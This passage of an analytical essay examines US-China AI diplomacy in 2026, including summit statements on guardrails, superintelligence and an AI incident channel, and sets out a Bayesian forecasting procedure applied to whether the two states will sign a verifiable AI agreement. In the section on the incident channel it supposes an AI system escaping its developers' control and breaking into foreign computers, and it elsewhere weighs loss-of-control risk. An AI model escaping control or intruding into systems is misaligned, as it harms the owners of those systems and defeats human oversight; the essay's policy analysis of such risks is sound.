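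Some of the later omissions have ordinary explanations. The White House's May 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), was written for American workers, farmers and manufacturers, and it focused on aircraft and soybeans. China's foreign ministry announced the AI dialogue a few days later, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). But the difference over scope is important. Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state groups, which would restrict China more than the United States because Chinese companies release many of their strongest models for anyone to download. Beijing described the dialogue in general terms and so avoided committing itself on that point.

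In September the disagreement was partly about what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's claim that both sides would adopt Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese release used only "AI", according to *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Wang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Chinese officials have not adopted the new term since. In the Chinese-language report of the Shenzhen meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Trump proposes cooperation on "super intelligence" and Xi talks about "artificial intelligence". The English version leaves out Trump's proposal, but it is shorter throughout, so the omission may not be significant.

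A more serious gap is in how the two governments understand their agreement to build a relationship based on "fairness" and "reciprocity". In a briefing reported in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Wang Yi said that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". An American plan for unchallenged technological dominance plainly does not meet that definition, and neither would a Chinese attempt to dominate AI. Nothing suggests that Trump thought he was giving up the aim of winning. Each government can now accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

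Reports of "guardrails" need similar caution. In September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that officials were discussing guardrails while Trump publicly rejected them. After Shenzhen, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to set some up and had talked about superintelligence without defining it. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The two reports are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary or apply only to the two governments' armed forces. Xinhua did not report any guardrails.

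A government can more easily deny a joint commitment later if its own account leaves that commitment out. It is therefore safest to treat as agreed only what both governments have published: human control over nuclear use, further talks, and a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel, although Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would count.

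The channel could become the most informative of the three. Suppose an American or Chinese AI system escaped its developers' control and broke into computers in the other country. A government that reported this promptly would embarrass itself and reveal something about its technology to a rival. A government relying on a secret lead would be more reluctant to report it. Using the channel would therefore be much better evidence of a government's intentions than promising to use it.

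### Whose dominance would be worse?

Many people who think AI could give one country lasting dominance assume that an American victory would be better. Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. In April 2025 Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, asked on the forum LessWrong whether anyone had justified this assumption, and what life would be like for a non-citizen under each country's dominance.

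One justification is that Americans have thought harder about the dangers. In 2025 its defenders could point to company heads, Pentagon advisers and wealthy donors who took superintelligence seriously, while China's leaders seemed to be racing to catch up without giving it much thought. This argument is weaker now because it relied on what people in each country were saying. Within about eighteen months, Xi was talking about loss of control and *Qiushi* was discussing human survival, while Trump was dismissing global rules as a scheme. The remaining argument is about institutions, since the United States has more independent researchers who can criticise the government and American companies.

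China last fought a major war in 1979. Since then, the United States has invaded Afghanistan and Iraq, and in 2026 it attacked Iran. People outside both countries might reasonably find China's record abroad more reassuring, even after allowing for its earlier weakness. But the United States has the better record at home. Nothing its government has done to its own citizens in recent decades resembles the detentions in Xinjiang. Domestic records matter to foreigners too, because a government with overwhelming power might come to treat them as it already treats the people it rules.

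The strongest argument for preferring American dominance is that the American political system puts checks on the government. Voters can remove a president, newspapers can expose one, and a company can sue the Pentagon and sometimes win. These checks are weaker protection for the rest of the world, because foreigners can't vote in American elections. They also depend partly on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and a government that replaced many of those people with obedient AI would face fewer refusals. alesziegler, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the American political system is better than the Chinese one but has no confidence that superintelligence developed in a democracy would be good for humanity.

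alesziegler draws a practical conclusion, that restricting China's access to chips makes sense only for someone who is very confident that American superintelligence would turn out well and less confident about the Chinese kind. That is slightly too strict, because what matters is the gap between the two and the price of widening America's lead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises the chance that everyone loses control of AI from 10% to 15%. Suppose it also raises the chance of an American rather than a Chinese victory, if control is kept, from 70% to 80%. If an American victory has a 60% chance of turning out well and a Chinese one 40%, racing lowers the overall chance of a good outcome from 48.6% to 47.6%. If those chances are instead 80% and 20%, racing raises the overall chance from 55.8% to 57.8%. On these assumptions, racing is worthwhile only if an American victory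 is more than twice as likely to turn out well as a Chinese one. People in Taipei and Tehran could reasonably disagree about whether an American victory meets that condition.

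## Turning a statement into a forecast

Nearly all the likelihood ratios in the examples so far were invented. Real forecasts rely on guesses too, because nobody can count how often an expansive government would give a particular assurance. But a forecaster can make the guesses in an order that leaves less room for wishful thinking, and write them down so that other people can dispute them one at a time. One workable procedure has seven steps:

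1. Write a question that events can settle. "Can China be trusted on AI?" will never have an answer. "Will China report an AI incident to the United States through the new channel before July 2027?" will have one, if the forecaster also decides what counts as an incident and whose word to accept.
2. Find a base rate before reading the statement, by asking how often governments in a similar position have done the thing in question. People who read the statement first tend to choose past cases that fit it.
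3. List the rival explanations for the statement, including dull ones such as an approaching election or a badly briefed speaker.
4. Estimate how probable the statement would be under each explanation, using the words the government chose and not a stronger or weaker paraphrase.
5. Revise those estimates for audience, cost, precision and visibility. An order to a government's own officials usually separates the explanations better than a television interview does, and a specific promise does so better than a vague one, especially if outsiders would notice a breach.
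6. Count a repeated slogan once, unless an insincere government would by now have had a reason to drop it.
7. Write down which future events would change the forecast, and by how much, before any of them happens.

### Heuer's method and its tests

The list of rival explanations and the list of future events both come from analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method that CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps. The analyst lists the hypotheses, lists the evidence, puts both in a table, and deletes any evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, which would include an assurance that every government gives. The analyst then tries to disprove each hypothesis, checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two pieces of evidence, reports how likely each hypothesis is, and names events that would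 show that things were taking a different course.

Heuer called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) a "proven process", and American and British government handbooks recommend it, but the experimental results have been disappointing. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned ACH with colleagues who had not. Both groups estimated how likely a person was to belong to each of four tribes, a task with a correct statistical answer. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent with one another. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the same fifty analysts had worked. Those trained in ACH did not follow all its steps, and they were less likely than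 the others to use the base rates.

Analysts neglect base rates partly because of the method, which is to look only for the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 95% chance that a government is bluffing and a 5% chance that it is serious, and then finds one piece of evidence that is twice as likely if it is serious. A forecaster following the method would choose "serious", but by Bayes' rule the chance that the government is serious is still only about 10%.

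Fifty people doing one artificial task cannot settle whether ACH helps with real questions, where much of the difficulty is thinking of the right hypotheses. ACH also leaves a record that a colleague can check. But the largest improvement in the experiment came when Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. I would keep Heuer's table for thinking of hypotheses and recording the reasoning, and do the arithmetic separately.

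### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Asking a precise question, starting from a base rate and keeping score are practices that come from research on forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political predictions from 284 experts over about two decades, and reported in 2005 that the experts had done little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Simple rules that extrapolated from the past did better than the experts.

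Later results were more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions on world events. The researchers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not, so the rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

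Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training in probability made its forecasters 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones in each of the four years. People who mentioned comparable past cases when explaining their forecasts also tended to do better. So did people who revised their forecasts often and in small steps, according to a 2020 study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues. The training result is the firmest of the three because forecasters were assigned to training at random, whereas the other two habits may just be more common among careful people, who would forecast better anyway.

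This is better support than ACH has, but for a limited kind of question. Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year and were about events such as the signing of a treaty or the fall of a leader. Very few people would need such a forecast to decide whether a government might one day abuse overwhelming power.

### Will Washington and Beijing sign a verifiable AI agreement?

The procedure is easiest to judge on a question with a deadline. The example here is whether the United States and China will sign, by December 31, 2027, a written AI agreement that includes a means of verification. The probabilities below are illustrative.

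To count, the document must commit both governments to do, or not do, something with AI, and must give each a way to check that doesn't depend on the other's word. Visits to data centres would be one such way. The channel for AI incidents would not count, and neither would the military crisis memorandum that the two governments agreed in September to sign. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) describes that memorandum as a step in crisis communications. A plan to try out inspection methods would count only if it came with a commitment for the inspectors to check. A document whose text stays secret would not count.

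For a base rate, the forecaster can look for signed arrangements of any kind that let one of these countries check something inside the other. There have been at least three since they established diplomatic relations in 1979:

- The 1985 agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation provided for visits and exchanges of information.
- Letters exchanged in 2004 let American officials check how Chinese buyers were using sensitive exports.
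- A 2022 protocol let American regulators inspect the firms that audit Chinese companies.

Three in 48 years is a rate of about 6% a year, or nearly 7% for the 13 months that remain. That rate covers all subjects, so the figure for AI alone should be lower. The 2022 protocol also came only after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, and nobody has made a comparable threat over AI. On the other hand, AI came up at all three meetings between Trump and Xi this year. But the first American and Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons, which began in November 1969, took two and a half years to produce a treaty. I start at 4%, and wouldn't argue much with someone who started at 2% or 8%.

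After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump told NBC that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", but added that the two had not discussed what "minimum" meant, BigGo Finance reported. The administration may want limits that it can check, or only voluntary or undefined ones. It may also want no limits at all, and just be saying something agreeable after a summit to an American public worried about AI. In a September poll cited in KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

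| What the administration wants | Probability before the remark | Chance of such a remark | Probability after the remark | Chance of a qualifying agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits it can check | 10% | 80% | 13% | 25% |
| Voluntary or undefined limits | 40% | 70% | 46% | 3% |
| No limits | 50% | 50% | 41% | 0.6% |

The starting forecast of 4% comes from multiplying each probability in the second column by the chance of an agreement in the last column and adding the results. Using the fourth column instead of the second gives 4.9%, so the remark raises the forecast by about one percentage point, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.24.

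The chances of the remark are close together because it was vague and easy to make, and because Trump had already said much the same. In May, after the Beijing summit, he said that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", and when a reporter asked which ones, he answered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (*Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, The Star, 2026). Four months later nobody had signed anything, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

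On the day of the NBC interview, Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both backed safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). A forecaster who treated the May remark, the two November interviews and Bessent's account of the summit as four separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.24, would reach 9%. That would nearly double the forecast, even though all four may repeat the same talking point.

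Trump also made contrary remarks between May and November. On September 24 he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the Justice Department (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). Five days later, KSL reported, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. These remarks are part of why the table starts "no limits" at a probability of 50%. Someone who thinks the November remark was a real change of mind could reasonably give it a higher ratio, but should then expect officials' next actions to show some sign of it.

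An inspection trial would be much stronger evidence, for example if by June 2027 each country had agreed to let a few of the other's experts check the chips at one civilian data centre. I'd guess the chance of such a trial is 30% if the governments go on to sign a qualifying agreement by the deadline, and 3% if they don't. The drafters would have good reason to want a trial first, since Shih and colleagues say the available methods still need testing. The likelihood ratio would be 10, so a trial would raise the forecast from 4.9% to about 34%. If June passed without one, the forecast would fall to 3.6%, and a little further because less time would be left.

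The forecast is 34% rather than 80% because governments can agree to a trial to put off a decision, and because a successful trial would leave them with the harder job of agreeing on what to limit. The forecast also depends on the base rate. With the same two ratios, a forecaster who began at 2% would reach 20% after the trial, and one who began at 10% would reach 58%. So two people who disagree about the forecast at that stage are more likely to disagree about the base rate than about what Trump meant.

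Smaller developments could change the forecast first. AsiaOne reported that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments published the same definition of "guardrails" there, I would double the odds, raising the forecast to about 9%. Another interview about guardrails should not change the forecast.

### How would a state use a decisive advantage?

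It is harder to predict whether a government with a decisive strategic advantage in AI would use it to dominate others, but a forecaster can at least make the question precise. If a given country gains such an advantage by 2040, will it use or threaten force within ten years to take control of a rival great power's territory or government?

It helps to ask separately whether the country gets the technology, who governs the country by then and what they want, and whether anything would restrain them. The answers are related, so we should estimate each probability assuming the earlier steps have happened. For instance, leaders who want to dominate other countries are more likely to have removed the officials who would have refused to help. The figures below are again illustrative, and I think an informed person could believe any of them.

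| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country gains a decisive advantage by 2040 | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Its leaders then want to exploit it | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Nothing restrains them | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Domination, if the country gets the advantage | 6% | 24% | 63% |
| Domination overall | 0.1% | 2.4% | 19% |

The high overall estimate is more than 150 times the low one. Combining all the low figures, or all the high ones, exaggerates the spread somewhat, but even the estimate in the middle column could easily be several times too high or too low.

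Evidence about today's leaders does little to narrow the forecast. The United States will hold presidential elections in 2028, 2032 and 2036, and Xi would turn 87 in 2040. If the people who gave an assurance were still in charge, one with the earlier ratio of 1.06 would lower the middle estimate of domination, given the advantage, from 24% to 23%. The effect would be smaller if they had gone, or if their aims had changed as dominance came within reach (the type shift problem). Learning whether a country's AI systems would refuse illegal orders, or whether its legislature could stop an operation that involved no soldiers, could move the forecast much further.

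We also can't check whether forecasts like these are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. That would take dozens of forecasts with known results, and no country has ever had a decisive advantage of this kind. Even if we count the American nuclear monopoly as one case of restraint, the range of plausible rates remains wide. If we start by treating every rate of restraint from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after that one case there is a 90% chance that the rate lies between 22% and 97%.

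A forecaster's good record on short-term questions is only modest reassurance. Someone who is excellent at predicting whether two governments will sign a document within a year has shown skill at reading negotiations between states that can hurt each other. I don't think anyone knows whether that skill carries over to a world in which one state can no longer hurt the other. Reporting the range would be more honest than reporting 2.4%.

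### Common errors

Analysts should estimate the likelihood ratios of a rival's hostile and friendly statements before deciding which ones show its real intentions. Some people believe the hostile statements and dismiss the friendly ones. An official in Beijing, for example, might believe Trump when he says he wants to stay ahead of China but treat his talk of guardrails as a trick. Hostile statements are sometimes the better evidence, as when Bismarck risked Germany's good relations with Russia to send a warning. But Trump would be about as likely to talk of winning whether or not he intended to coerce China. That talk therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and it deserves no more weight than the guardrails remark.

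Forecasters also go wrong when they treat a state as if everyone in it wanted the same thing. AsiaOne reported that Bessent had earlier described differences between his department and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, but played them down in November, saying everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions. In the Senate, negotiations between the parties on AI rules had stalled by late September, though Senator Ted Cruz hoped to resume them after the midterm elections. Several of these people could delay or weaken an agreement, and a forecaster who asks what "America" wants will miss that. China has disagreements too, but outsiders see fewer of them and easily mistake a lack of news for unity. Leaders also make claims about each other's positions. Trump's statement in September that China shared his opposition to guardrails was evidence of what he wanted people to think.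 Two months earlier, Xi had publicly called for new laws and technical monitoring.

The hardest error to notice in oneself is judging one's own government by its words and its rivals by their actions. According to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees the other as the problem. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before Trump spoke of guardrails. Xi called for cooperation while the dispute over China's supplies of rare earths continued. An American reader can easily treat Trump's remark as policy and the chip restrictions as a precaution, but China's rare earth controls as its real policy and Xi's speech as propaganda. A Chinese reader can draw the opposite conclusions from the same facts.

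One remedy is to swap the countries. Suppose China led in AI chips and cut off American buyers on a Monday, and its president told a television interviewer that Thursday that some minimum guardrails would be good, without saying what they were. An American forecaster who would give that remark a ratio of 1.05 should not give Trump's remark 1.24 unless they can identify something in the two governments' records or institutions that accounts for the difference.
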